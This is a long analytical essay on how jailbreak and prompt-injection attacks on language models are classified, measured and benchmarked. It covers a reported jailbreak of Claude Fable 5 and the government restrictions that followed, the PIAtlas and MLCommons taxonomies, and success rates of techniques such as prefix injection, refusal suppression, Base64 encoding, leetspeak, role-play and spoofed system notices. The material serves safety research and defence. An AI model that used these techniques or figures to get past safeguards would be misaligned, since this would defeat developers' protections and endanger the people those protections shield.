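The lack of an agreed scale had consequences that month. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a restricted version of its Mythos model, which is very good at hacking. CNAS gives this account of what followed. Within days, US officials heard that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken the model and apparently obtained information useful for cyberattacks. Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and take the model offline. The Commerce Department then used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from the model, including those living in the United States. Anthropic responded by cutting off all public access. The government had never used these powers to restrict an AI model.

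The jailbreak was thus the stated reason for the action, and the two sides disagreed about how serious it was. Anthropic called it "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" for which it had seen only "verbal evidence". The administration said the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner". Both statements can be true, because Anthropic was describing the jailbreak's breadth and the administration was vouching for the evidence. An outsider can't learn from either statement what the model revealed or whether an attacker could have found it elsewhere.

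Under Anthropic's draft scale, published when the model returned at the end of June, a narrow jailbreak that works on only one vulnerability gets no points for breadth, but testers can still raise its level if that vulnerability is dangerous enough. The jailbreak would be less serious if only a trusted partner knew the technique. If several companies found it independently within days, attackers might have found it too.

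It is also not obvious who should grade severity. Anthropic worked with partners on its scale and asked for criticism, but it drafted the scale just after a dispute in which a low grade would have helped it. Gleave, who has experience testing models for many developers before release, writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that developers listen to reports but contest the severity, set their own timetable for fixes and do not promise to act. CNAS proposes that two US government bodies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency, reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on other models and assess its severity. That would give the government its own evidence, but officials who want to restrict a model, or to avoid restricting one, also have an interest in the grade.

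### Why technique and intent do not determine severity

The same technique can have very different results. A role-play may get a translation assistant to print a silly phrase or get a stronger model to write a working exploit. The wording affects how easily other people can reuse an attack, since anyone can paste a short story, while a string tuned to one model may not work on others. But how easily people can find an attack depends on whether someone has published the text, and classifying the attack by linguistic level doesn't capture that.

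Intent is a better guide to severity than technique, because it concerns the result. However, Rao and colleagues' category of misaligned content includes both an insult and instructions for a bomb. Finer categories narrow the range of severity but don't determine it. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. The flaw became public in December 2021, and jailbreaking a model into finding it that month, when no other tool could, would have produced a large capability gain. Doing so today would produce none, because every security scanner detects the flaw, even though the request, the technique and the model's behaviour could be identical.

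A jailbreak can get past a filter without giving the user anything the developer considers dangerous. Anthropic sets Fable 5's filters to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones get through. If someone rewords a blocked request about ordinary security research and it gets through, a yes-or-no judge would record a successful jailbreak, even though Anthropic would have preferred to allow the request.

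The seriousness of prompt leaking varies just as much from one company to another. Anthropic publishes its models' system prompts and does not try to stop users from extracting them. If another company has put a password in its developer instructions, the same attack with the same intent could give a stranger access to its customers' data.

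## Classifying attacks by mechanism, and rules for assigning labels

Several researchers sort attacks by mechanism, meaning how an attack gets a model to comply. An attack's linguistic level and intent do not explain this. Some researchers look for the mechanism in the model's training, others in the part of the text that influences the model. Many attacks combine several mechanisms, so a classification needs a rule for labelling combinations.

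### Two ways safety training can fail

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, traced jailbreaks to two weaknesses of safety training, which they call competing objectives and mismatched generalisation.

Competing objectives arise because developers train a model to continue text, to follow instructions and to be safe. An attacker can write a prompt that makes these goals conflict. In prefix injection, for example, the attacker tells the model to start its answer with cheerful words of agreement. The model follows this instruction because it looks harmless. Refusals rarely follow such words in the model's pretraining text, so the model goes on to answer the request. In refusal suppression, the attacker bans apologies and the words that refusals usually contain, which leaves the model few ways to begin a refusal.

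Mismatched generalisation is the gap between a model's abilities and the narrower range of text that its safety training covers. GPT-4 could read Base64, but its safety training probably contained no harmful requests in that encoding. It could therefore follow a harmful request written in Base64 without having learned to refuse one.

Wei and colleagues tested these explanations by comparing attacks with altered versions of the same attacks. The table shows the share of 32 harmful requests that GPT-4 answered. An answer counted if it was on topic, even if it was inaccurate.

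| Attack | Requests answered |
|---|---|
| None (the plain request) | 3% |
| Prefix injection | 22% |
| The same, but the answer must start with "Hello!" | 6% |
| Refusal suppression | 25% |
| The same, with the rules reversed | 0% |
| Request and answer both in Base64 | 34% |
| Only the request in Base64 | 9% |
| Only the answer in Base64 | 6% |

The opening words clearly mattered, since a neutral greeting had little effect. The comparison for refusal suppression is harder to interpret, because the reversed rules encourage the model to apologise and may have increased refusals. The counts are also small, since 22% is seven requests and 6% is two.

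The Base64 attack, Wei and colleagues' main example of mismatched generalisation, was far more effective when the answer was encoded as well as the request. They infer that what the model has already written affects whether it refuses. Prefix injection, their main example of competing objectives, exploits the same effect, so the two weaknesses seem to overlap. Wei and colleagues could not examine the training of GPT-4 or Claude, so their evidence for both weaknesses is indirect.

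Wei et al. also argue that larger models will not solve the problem of jailbreaks. The conflict between following instructions and staying safe comes from how developers train models, and attackers can exploit any new ability that safety training may have missed. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a less capable model than GPT-4, gave unclear responses to 91% of the requests in the main Base64 attack, apparently because it could not decode them. GPT-4 was vulnerable to the attack because it could decode the requests.

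Training against one technique did not protect a model from others. Claude v1.3, an early Anthropic model, refused every harmful request framed as role-play. It also refused a harmless role-play request, which suggests that it had learned to reject the format. Yet for each of the 32 harmful requests, at least one other attack worked.

### Relating the weaknesses to training data

Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, tried to define these weaknesses more precisely. They picture all the text from a model's first round of training as a region in which every text has a score from 0 to 1 for helpfulness and another for harmfulness. The preference data, meaning the responses that people have rated for safety training, cover only part of that region. This gives them four categories of attack:

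- Attacks on competing objectives use requests whose answers would be both helpful and harmful, so that the model may put helpfulness first.
- Attacks on mismatched generalisation use kinds of text that the model knows from its first round of training but that the preference data do not cover.
- Attacks on weak robustness use kinds of harmful text that the preference data do cover, but with too few examples. Small changes to a request can then get past the model's safeguards.
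- Mixed attacks exploit at least two of these weaknesses.

Whether an attack exploits mismatched generalisation or weak robustness depends on how many relevant examples the preference data contain, which outsiders usually cannot find out. An attack's label can also change as the data change. If a developer starts with no examples of refusals in Base64, then adds a handful, and later adds thousands, the same encoded request would first exploit mismatched generalisation, then weak robustness, and eventually might stop working. The request could also belong to different categories for two models released on the same day.

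This matters less to a developer, who has the data and wants to know what to add. It is a serious drawback for a public dataset, whose labels should still be right when the next model comes out.

### Six decisions about an instruction

Damianakis and Psounis avoid this problem in PIAtlas by excluding causes in training from the classification. They keep the attacker's request fixed and ask what else in the text the attacker can change to make the model comply.

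PIAtlas bases its classes on a simplified account of how a model handles an instruction. In this account, the model makes six decisions: what the text says, where it came from, whether it contains an instruction that outranks the others, whether the reasons for obeying are good enough, whether the request is acceptable in the current situation, and what form the answer should take. Each decision depends on a different part of the text, and PIAtlas has one class for each part. Every example in the table is an attempt to make a translation assistant print a silly phrase.

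| Class | What the attacker changes | Example | A defence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | The instruction itself | An order to stop translating and print the phrase | Training the model to rank instructions by authority |
| Structural spoofing | The apparent source | The same order inside a fake system notice | Keeping instructions and data structurally separate |
| Obfuscation | How easily a filter can read the text | The order in leetspeak | Decoding text before checking it |
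| Social engineering | The reason to comply | A claim that the user's boss needs the phrase | Verifying authority outside the conversation |
| Scenario framing | The situation | A game in which the assistant plays a parrot | Training the model to behave the same way in any role |
| Output coercion | The form of the response | A ban on refusing or asking questions | Checking the output |

The classes contain 34 techniques and 131 sub-techniques. Each class has its own basis for dividing them. Social engineering, for instance, uses the kind of persuasion, and structural spoofing uses the trusted element that the text imitates. A technique must also act on the model, not on a human reader. White text on a white web page counts as delivery because it hides an instruction from people, while invisible characters that reach the model count as obfuscation.

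Damianakis and Psounis use six classes partly because an attacker can change any of the six parts while leaving the other five alone. They also checked 1,488 categories from 44 earlier classifications and found none that needed a seventh class. Of those categories, 779 fitted at least one of the six classes, and the other 709 concerned something else, such as the attacker's goal.

That check is easier to pass than it sounds. Any text that gives an instruction meets the test for instruction manipulation, so an unfamiliar attack will nearly always fit at least one class. The same people also designed the classes and sorted the categories into them.

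They would add a class only if a new kind of attack met four conditions:

1. It works through a part of the text that no existing class covers.
2. It cannot become a technique within an existing class without changing how it works.
3. It appears in at least three independent public sources or disclosed incidents.
4. It calls for a different kind of defence from those that target the existing classes.

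An attack that fails either of the first two conditions counts as a technique or sub-technique. The rules do not cover an attack that works in a new way but has appeared in only two sources. The fourth condition could also delay a new class until somebody thinks of a defence.

Two classes would merge if all the techniques of one could fit into the other, or if models turned out to process both parts in a single decision. Researchers would have to look inside models to establish the second condition. In experiments on role tags by Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, models inferred where a text came from partly from its style, so a fake system tag and a paragraph in an official tone may affect the same decision. But PIAtlas puts the tag under structural spoofing and a claim of authority in prose under social engineering.

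### How the linguistic levels map onto the classes

Damianakis and Psounis also compared PIAtlas with earlier schemes category by category. The categories in which they placed Rao and colleagues' techniques do not match the five linguistic levels.

| Technique | Linguistic level | PIAtlas class |
|---|---|---|
| Leetspeak, Base64, transliteration | Orthographic | Obfuscation |
| Machine-made strings | Lexical | Obfuscation |
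| Unfinished sentence | Morpho-syntactic | Output coercion |
| Direct instruction | Semantic | Instruction manipulation |
| Few-shot hacking | Semantic | Instruction manipulation |
| Instruction repetition | Pragmatic | Instruction manipulation, plus social engineering if the attacker pleads |
| Indirect task deflection | Pragmatic | Instruction manipulation |
| Cognitive hacking | Pragmatic | Scenario framing |

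An order is at the semantic level if the attacker gives it once and at the pragmatic level if the attacker repeats it, but PIAtlas treats both as manipulation of the instruction. Rao and colleagues placed prefix injection at the morpho-syntactic level and refusal suppression at the semantic level, while PIAtlas classifies both as output coercion. Wei and colleagues likewise explain both by competing objectives. Grouping them makes practical sense because a filter that checks the model's output could catch either one.

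PIAtlas has a class for text that imitates a trusted source, which the linguistic levels lack. Of the 29 schemes that Damianakis and Psounis compared in detail, only eight have a named category for it.

The six classes group together some attacks that the levels separate. The obfuscation class covers misspellings, translations, paraphrases and requests written as program code, whereas the levels at least separate spelling changes from other changes. This would help someone who wanted to add spelling variants to every attack in a test. PIAtlas makes similar distinctions only among its techniques. It also has no labels for goals, so unlike Rao and colleagues' scheme, it cannot distinguish an attempt to get the developer instructions from an attempt to make the model print a silly phrase.

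### Attacks that combine techniques

Composite attacks, which combine two or more techniques, are common. Damianakis and Psounis had a language model label 4,663 attack templates (attacks with the request left blank) from thirteen benchmarks. About 62% belonged to two or more classes. However, 99% belonged to the instruction manipulation class, so even a simple order in leetspeak counts as a combination. By a stricter count requiring at least three classes, about 23% of the templates were composite, compared with 77% of a sample from LLMail-Inject, a public competition to attack a simulated email assistant.

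Combining techniques can get a model to answer requests that it refuses when each technique is used alone. Wei and colleagues tried prefix injection, refusal suppression and Base64 on Claude v1.3 with the same 32 requests. Used separately, prefix injection got answers to none of the requests, refusal suppression to five and Base64 to 12. Used together, they got answers to 21. The separate techniques got answers to at most 17 different requests, so at least four requests got an answer only when the techniques were combined.

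*Jailbroken*'s two failure modes offer different explanations for why combining techniques can work. According to *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026), a model may resist each technique alone, but a combination can take the prompt beyond anything that safety training covered. That would be mismatched generalisation, but competing objectives could also be responsible, since each extra instruction gives the model another reason to comply. Success counts alone cannot show which explanation is right.

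### Three rules for labelling combinations

Rao and colleagues allow a text to have several labels but give annotators no procedure for deciding which of its features deserve one.

Damianakis and Psounis also allow several labels, but they attach each label to a span, the shortest stretch of text that changes one of the six parts. Two classes can share a span only if one of them is obfuscation, because a command written in leetspeak is both a command and a disguise. Annotators apply six tests in a fixed order, starting with obfuscation because they have to decode a text before applying the others. They then check for structural spoofing, output coercion, scenario framing, social engineering and, last, instruction manipulation. They assign a text every class whose test it passes.

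Written rules settle the close cases, and an annotator can apply them without guessing what the attacker intended. An attack is scenario framing if the attacker gives the model a role, but social engineering if the attacker claims a role for themselves. Inventing an earlier statement by the assistant is structural spoofing, while dictating what it says next is output coercion.

Maple and colleagues require exactly one category for each attack. Their classification for MLCommons has four families, each with narrower categories inside it:

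- Perturbation changes the spelling or wording of a request but keeps its meaning.
- Encoding abuse hides the request in an encoding or a rigid format.
- Overt carriers openly tell the model to override its rules or adopt a persona.
- Composition and ordering relies on how the attacker arranges the text, for example by putting harmless context before a harmful request or splitting the request into fragments.

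Annotators assign each attack to the category of its dominant mechanism. If no mechanism clearly dominates, Maple and colleagues set the attack aside for a later version of the classification.

Suppose a user tells the translation assistant that it is now a parrot, orders it to stop translating and print a silly phrase, spells the phrase with digits in place of some letters, and demands that the reply contain nothing else. The table applies the three schemes to each feature. The MLCommons scheme covers only attacks on safety rules, so its column shows how it would classify a forbidden request built the same way.

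| Feature | Linguistic level | PIAtlas | MLCommons |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parrot role | Pragmatic | Scenario framing | Overt carriers |
| The order to stop translating | Semantic | Instruction manipulation | Overt carriers |
| Digits in place of letters | Orthographic | Obfuscation | Perturbation |
| The demand for nothing else | Semantic, as part of the order | Output coercion | Encoding abuse |
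| **Label for the whole text** | Three levels | Four classes | Overt carriers, or left out |

Under Rao and colleagues' scheme, the text would also get an intent label, goal hijacking. An MLCommons annotator would probably choose overt carriers, because two of the features belong there. But the dominant mechanism may not be the one with the most features. If a filter blocks the phrase in its normal spelling, the attack may work because of the digits. Peláez-González and colleagues would probably call the text a mixed attack, which is also a single label but does not record what the mixture contains.

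### The case for one label and the case for several

Maple and colleagues want results that an outside auditor can check. If every attack has only one category, the category counts add up to the total number of attacks. Two organisations that build tests from the same categories can compare their success rates. Maple and colleagues also want labels to last. Later versions of the classification may add narrower categories, but the broader ones keep their meaning, so nobody has to relabel old attacks.

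Giving an attack a single label can misrepresent what worked. In an invented example, ten attacks use leetspeak, ten use a role-play, and ten use both. Only the ten that use both succeed.

| Labelling rule | Success rate for leetspeak | Success rate for role-play |
|---|---|---|
| Every technique gets a label | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| One label, with role-play dominant | 0 of 10 | 10 of 20 |
| Combinations left out | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

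None of these figures shows that the combination always works and its parts never do. If each attack can have several labels, a researcher can later calculate how often attacks with both labels succeed, which is impossible if each attack has only one. Leaving out combinations is worse, because the model would then appear to resist every attack.

The exclusion could matter a lot in practice. The most successful attack that Wei and colleagues tried on GPT-4 combined several techniques and got answers to 94% of the requests. The three techniques in the simplest combination they tested each got answers to at most 34% when used alone.

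Giving each attack several labels also makes the number of possible combinations grow quickly. The 4,663 templates in PIAtlas have 631 different sets of technique labels, an average of about seven templates per set, which is too few for a useful success rate. Grouping the templates by class gives only 41 different sets, but developers can't tell which disguise worked from a class as broad as obfuscation.

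A benchmark could record every technique an attack uses and also assign the attack one main category for its headline figures. An auditor would get category counts that sum to the total number of attacks, and a researcher could still study combinations of techniques.

The one-category rule also requires categories that do not overlap, but some in the MLCommons scheme's perturbation family do. Maple and colleagues say that an attack's category should depend only on what an annotator can observe in the prompt. Yet they separate paraphrases written by hand for one prompt from paraphrases generated automatically for reuse. The two could be identical, so an annotator with only the text could not tell which category applies. PIAtlas avoids this problem because its categories do not depend on how the attacker found the text.

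### Do annotators agree?

These rules are useful only if different people apply them the same way. For PIAtlas, the language model Claude Opus 5.5 labelled 8,663 templates and quoted the words that justified each label. The first author, Damianakis, then labelled 300 of the templates without knowing the model's labels or which dataset each came from.

Damianakis and Psounis report a micro-F1 score of 0.97 for classes and 0.92 for techniques. Micro-F1 pools the labels from all the templates and runs from 0 to 1. For classes, the model assigned 800 labels and the author 776, and their published agreement figures imply that 767 of these matched:

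2 × 767 / (800 + 776) ≈ 0.97

Almost every template uses instruction manipulation, so that label is easy to get right. Excluding the label lowers the score only slightly, to about 0.96.

The scores are lower for whole templates. The model and the author chose exactly the same classes for 87% of templates, but exactly the same techniques for only 56%. One extra or missing technique makes a template count as a mismatch, so few templates can match exactly even when most individual labels do. Anyone using the data to study one technique can expect a fair number of errors.

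The model also tended to assign too many labels. It labeled 142 templates as social engineering, while the author labeled 131. For obfuscation, the model's count was 110 and the author's was 100. Damianakis and Psounis used such differences to correct their estimates for the whole dataset, which lowered the share of social engineering in the competition sample from 67% to 59%.

Agreement with an author of the scheme is weaker evidence than agreement between independent annotators. Damianakis helped write the definitions and the rules for close cases, and the model received the same rules with worked examples. A high score shows that the model applies them much as Damianakis does. Someone from another laboratory, with only the written rules, might read them differently. No second person labelled the sample, so nobody knows how often two people would disagree. The model labelled 64 templates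 a second time and scored 0.99 for classes, but this shows only that it is consistent with itself.

Independent annotators can disagree much more when categories are hard to apply, as two experts did when they sorted Hossain and colleagues' cyber-attack requests. The experts were classifying topics rather than techniques, so their results do not predict how much annotators would agree when using PIAtlas, but they do show why it is worth testing with outsiders.

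Maple and colleagues set a stricter standard in principle, requiring independent annotators to put the same prompt in the same category. They give each category a definition, cues for what to include and exclude, and an example. These should help, but requiring a single label does not ensure that annotators will choose the same one. The parrot attack, for example, could go under overt carriers or perturbation, or be set aside. A fair test would have annotators who did not design the scheme label a sample that includes such cases. Removing composite attacks first would make agreement look better than it is.

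Agreement also doesn't show whether the categories reflect real differences between attacks, since two people can consistently apply a bad rule. Damianakis and Psounis tried to check this without annotators. They used a program that turns each template into a list of numbers, instructed it to represent rhetorical strategy and ignore topic, and grouped templates with similar numbers into 33 clusters. The clusters scored 0.51 for how well they matched the PIAtlas labels, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Grouping the templates by benchmark scored 0.40.

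Much of that match came from within individual benchmarks. Two templates from the same benchmark shared a cluster 48% of the time if they had the same techniques and 9% of the time if they did not. Templates from different benchmarks shared a cluster only 0.2% of the time, whether or not they had the same techniques. The clusters reflected each benchmark's style of writing more than the techniques that the benchmarks had in common.

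## Whether the categories predict success and cover real attacks

Besides consistent labels, testers and developers need categories that predict which attacks will work, help a detector recognise them, or expose gaps in a benchmark.

### Predicting which attacks succeed

Published success rates are a poor basis for comparing techniques, because each paper uses its own requests, models and judge. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) removes these differences by running 30 published attacks on ten models with the same harmful requests and the same judge, GPT-4o. AI agents rebuilt each attack from its paper, and from the original code where available. Under each paper's own test conditions, the rebuilt attacks' success rates differed from the published ones by 5.7 percentage points on average.

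They sort each attack by how the attacker presents the request, which may involve rewording it, placing it in a story or role, writing it in a formal format such as code or a database query, obfuscating it, or combining several of these. They also sort it by how the attacker searches for a text that works, which may involve writing only one text, trying several versions, or revising the text after reading the target model's replies.

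Packaging made a large difference on GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. Attacks in formal formats succeeded 65.2% of the time, and those using obfuscation 26.0%. But on GPT-OSS-120B, another OpenAI model, which is open, attacks in formal formats succeeded only 2.1% of the time. Fang and colleagues suggest that companies train commercial assistants to handle code and specifications reliably, which may also make attacks in those formats more effective. They did not test this explanation.

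The best way to search also seemed to depend on the model. On GPT-4, attacks that used the model's replies succeeded 71.5% of the time, against 45.0% for attacks that tried several versions. On GPT-5.1, the first method succeeded 26.8% of the time and the second 50.9%.

Some of these averages come from very few attacks. Fang and colleagues tested only three formal attacks, and only five that try several versions. Two of those five are variants of a single attack, JAIL-CON, which also counts as obfuscation. The variants succeeded 94% and 90% of the time on GPT-5.1. If each average gives its attacks equal weight, one can calculate what it would be without them:

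| Category, on GPT-5.1 | Attacks | Average success | Average without JAIL-CON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obfuscation | 11 | 26.0% | 11.3% |
| Trying several versions | 5 | 50.9% | 23.5% |
| Using the model's replies | 6 | 26.8% | 26.8% |

Without JAIL-CON, trying several versions works slightly less well than using the model's replies, so the reversal between GPT-4 and GPT-5.1 disappears. The apparent weakness to one way of searching may therefore be a weakness to JAIL-CON. The obfuscation average is also misleading, because it is far below JAIL-CON's figure and more than twice the average for the other nine attacks.

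Success can vary a lot even between versions of the same attack. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) examines an attack that teaches a model a made-up code through examples and then sends the request in that code. The researchers tried 36 versions, which differed in the code and the number of examples, on three open models. On every model, the best version succeeded far more often than the average one, but many requests that failed with the best version succeeded with another. Reporting only the best version therefore overstates how well the attack usually works and understates how many requests an attacker could get answered by trying every version.

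*Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) estimates how much success depends on the individual prompt. The researchers fitted a statistical model that predicted success from the target model, the attack strategy, the scenario and whether the prompt used images. After they adjusted for these factors, prompts still differed widely, with a standard deviation of 1.92 in the log-odds of success. A prompt one standard deviation above average therefore has nearly seven times the average odds of success. If a typical prompt in some category works 20% of the time, one a standard deviation better works about 63% of the time, and one a standard deviation worse works about 3.5%.

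Some categories have nevertheless done well in more than one study. Maple and colleagues found the highest average success for role-plays and templates, and for structured wrappers. Across all ten models, Fang and colleagues also found the highest average success for formal formats (66.0%) and for stories and roles (60.1%), and the lowest for rewording (39.3%). The two studies used different requests and judges, so their agreement is some evidence that these techniques work widely. However, Maple and colleagues left one category, content framing and deception, out of their results because of a fault in the automated judge.

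Maple and colleagues found that the kind of harm predicted the outcome less well when attackers disguised the request. The gap between the harms with the highest and lowest rates of unsafe responses shrank from almost 19 percentage points to about 8.

### Does the category or the model matter more?

In Fang and colleagues' tests, the average success rate ranged from 9.13% on GPT-OSS-120B to 78.8% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a gap of about 70 percentage points. The gap was about 27 points between the best and worst packaging, and about 11 between the best and worst way of searching. By this rough measure, the model matters most. But the gap between models depends on which ones the researchers chose, and they included several from 2023 and 2024. Recent, well-defended models would probably show a smaller gap.

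Averages also hide how a category's success depends on the model. Formal formats had the highest average success rate across the ten models, but on GPT-OSS-120B they did worse than that model's overall average. A fuller analysis would measure how much of the variation among the 300 success rates comes from the model, the category, the particular combination of the two, and the differences between attacks in the same category.

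*AI Security Leaderboard* describes a more recent comparison, FAR.AI's ranking. In June and July 2026, testers combined 67 techniques in attacks on models from four developers. They used 360 harmful goals, divided equally among chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. The techniques allow more than 100 million combinations, so the testers drew 1,000 at random and had an experienced red-teamer assemble another 500. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more than 75% of the goals in at least one area.

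| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

Nothing produced a universal jailbreak on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the choice of technique made no difference to this count on those models. It made a large difference on the other two. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. The expert used the same list of techniques as the random combinations and spread the attacks evenly over its 23 core strategies. The advantage came from knowing which personas, encodings and follow-up messages to add or leave out.

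This is good evidence that narrow technique labels can predict success, at least on models with weak defences. A few techniques raised the success rate on both vulnerable models and in every area, while others had mixed effects. The expert's attacks and the random ones mostly exposed the same weak points, with a rank correlation of 0.93 between their success rates across the ten pairs of model and area (1 would mean an identical order).

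The counts of universal jailbreaks are probably too low. When people checked a sample of responses, they found that the automated judges had missed 23.6% of successful jailbreaks overall and 33% in biology. If the misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked on every biological goal would score only about 67% and would not count as universal. The misses are evidently not quite that even, because the expert found ten universal jailbreaks in biology for an earlier model, Grok 4.3.

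FAR.AI's testers also excluded attacks that adapt to the target model's replies, because they would have cost too much to run. They found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, although the UK's AI Security Institute had found one that April. OpenAI may have fixed that jailbreak before FAR.AI's tests, but a score of zero still shows resistance only to the kinds of attack tested.

Newer models still differ in how often jailbreaks succeed against them. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical weapons. In November 2026 tests, that chance was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

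### Helping a detector

*Guarding the Guardrails* describes a challenge that provided data for testing whether categories improve detection. In two-hour sessions, 48 master's students in Rome attacked Minerva-7B, a small model trained on Italian and English. They produced 1,364 conversations, mostly in Italian, with about three attacker messages in each. The attacks succeeded in only 185 conversations. The researchers labelled every conversation using seven families of technique: impersonation, privilege escalation, persuasion, cognitive overload, obfuscation, conflicting goals and data poisoning. A conversation could have several labels.

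Data poisoning here means corrupting the conversation, for example with false facts or a series of gradually more harmful requests. It had the highest success rate of the seven families, 17.2% (34 of 198 conversations), and obfuscation had the lowest, 9.4% (13 of 139). Part of that gap may be chance, because the counts are small and these are the highest and lowest of seven rates. Students who asked without using any technique succeeded in 6.4% of conversations.

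The researchers then tested GPT-5 as a detector by giving it the attacker's messages from 91 successful jailbreaks and asking whether the user was attempting a jailbreak. GPT-5 caught 60 of them (65.9%) without the taxonomy and 71 (78.0%) with the taxonomy in its instructions. With the taxonomy, it caught 13 that it had missed without it, and missed two that it had caught. A split that uneven would happen by chance less than 1% of the time, so the taxonomy probably changed GPT-5's judgements.

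It is less clear that the taxonomy improved GPT-5's judgements, because all 91 conversations were jailbreaks. A detector that flagged every conversation would have scored 100%. The taxonomy may have helped GPT-5 recognise attacks, or it may only have made GPT-5 more likely to flag any conversation. The researchers argue that a false alarm does less harm than a missed attack, but a company with millions of ordinary conversations would still need to know how many the detector blocks. Adding harmless conversations to the test would show how often this happens.

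A second experiment suggests that the taxonomy did not make GPT-5 much better at recognising techniques. GPT-5 read the conversation up to the model's last reply and had to name the techniques that were about to succeed. On average it found 22% of the correct families without the taxonomy and 26% with it. For the narrower techniques within each family, the figure rose from 14% to 20%. Naming every technique is harder than noticing that something is wrong, so GPT-5 could score this low and still be useful for detection. But the low scores make it unlikely that GPT-5 caught the extra jailbreaks by sorting them correctly.

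### How much of the known attack space benchmarks test

*Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) compared benchmarks with the published research. The researchers used a language model to extract attacks from 932 papers, merged the duplicates into 2,521 groups, and sorted these into 507 categories. Among the duplicates was GCG, a program that generates attack strings automatically, which appeared under 29 names. The researchers also added 106 categories for attacks that seemed possible but that none of the papers described.

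They then placed every category in a grid, with the attacker's targets as rows and the kinds of weakness or defence involved as columns. The table gives the number of categories in each cell. Bold marks the cells that at least one of three major benchmarks tests, in whole or in part.

| Target | Instructions | Persuasion | Obfuscation | Images and sound | Outside content | Model internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
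| Safety training | **78** | **108** | **125** | **53** | 0 | 13 |
| System and tools | 9 | 4 | 2 | 8 | **45** | 0 |
| Private information | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | **0** | 13 |
| Availability of the service | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 |

HarmBench, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests, covers the four bold cells in the first row. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test agents, meaning models that use tools to carry out tasks, and each covers the other two bold cells. Together the three benchmarks cover six of the 24 cells, or 25%. Iyer and colleagues checked three more benchmarks, which covered no additional cells.

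Coverage is much higher when measured by categories instead of cells, because the six covered cells contain 409 of the 507 categories, about 80%. Iyer and colleagues prefer the lower, cell-based figure because the higher one mostly reflects what researchers like to study. But the cell-based figure gives a cell with one category the same weight as a cell with 125. Both figures also overstate coverage, since a cell counts as covered if a benchmark tests anything in it. For example, HarmBench uses 18 attack methods, but its four cells contain 364 categories.

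One covered cell, stealing private information through outside content, contains no categories. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test such attacks, so the cell is probably empty because of how the researchers sorted the categories. Sorting requires judgement here too, and two people who independently placed 115 attacks in the grid chose the same cell 86% of the time.

No benchmark in the audit covers attacks on availability, the last row. Some such published attacks make a model generate 46 times as much text as usual, which could be very expensive for the company running it. Rao and colleagues' denial-of-service attacks were instead meant to make a model produce little or no text. The empty column for model internals is easier to excuse, because some of those attacks require access to the model's workings, which an outside tester of a closed model does not have.

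Damianakis and Psounis examined the wording of the attacks in four common agent benchmarks (AgentDojo, InjecAgent, ASB and AgentDyn) and found that each uses between two and four of the six PIAtlas classes. All four contain direct commands and text that imitates a trusted source, but none places an instruction in a role-play or other fictional situation. A defence could therefore do well on any of them without being tested against that technique.

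A benchmark with more attacks does not necessarily cover more classes. ASB's 2,000 templates cover only two of the six classes, while 20 templates from an early paper on indirect injection cover all six. Damianakis and Psounis recommend that every benchmark publish the share of its attacks in each class, so that users can see what it leaves out.

### What attackers use against a live defence

Benchmark designers usually write their attacks in advance. In LLMail-Inject, a competition to attack a simulated email assistant, participants could see how the assistant's defences responded and try again. Damianakis and Psounis compared a sample of 4,000 templates from the competition with the 4,663 from curated benchmarks.

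| Class | Curated benchmarks | Competition |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | 99% | 99% |
| Structural spoofing | 35% | 76% |
| Social engineering | 29% | 67% |
| Scenario framing | 14% | 4% |
| Output coercion | 8% | 12% |
| Obfuscation | 5% | 69% |

The difference is largest for obfuscation. ASB exaggerates it somewhat, because it supplies 43% of the curated templates and almost none of ASB's templates are obfuscated. Without ASB, the curated figure would be about 9%. The model that labelled the templates also applied the obfuscation label slightly too often, but neither problem is nearly large enough to explain the gap.

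The competition shows what attackers tried, and most attempts failed. Participants may have turned to disguise because a filter kept blocking their plain instructions, and then failed with the disguise as well. Testing whether disguise helped would require comparing the success rates of disguised and undisguised submissions against the same defence. The figures also come from one competition with one kind of assistant, and the attacks in the benchmarks were written for other tasks.

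Damianakis and Psounis classified 13 publicly disclosed incidents from 2024 to 2026, including attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot, Slack AI and GitHub Copilot. All 13 manipulated the instruction and five imitated a trusted source, but only one used obfuscation in its main form. Cisco Talos also found no elaborate encodings in the hackers' chat logs it studied. This may be because attackers disguise their text only when something blocks the plain version. The incidents are too few, and too concentrated in systems connected to tools, to show how common each technique is among real attackers.

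If that explanation is right, the best mix of attacks for a benchmark depends on the product. Plain instructions would realistically test an assistant without a filter, but testing one with a good filter would require many more disguised attacks.

### What the wording does not show

In many of the 13 incidents, the attack relied on how an ordinarily worded instruction was delivered. PIAtlas would correctly label an instruction in a hidden web-page comment as a plain command, but that label leaves out why nobody noticed the instruction.

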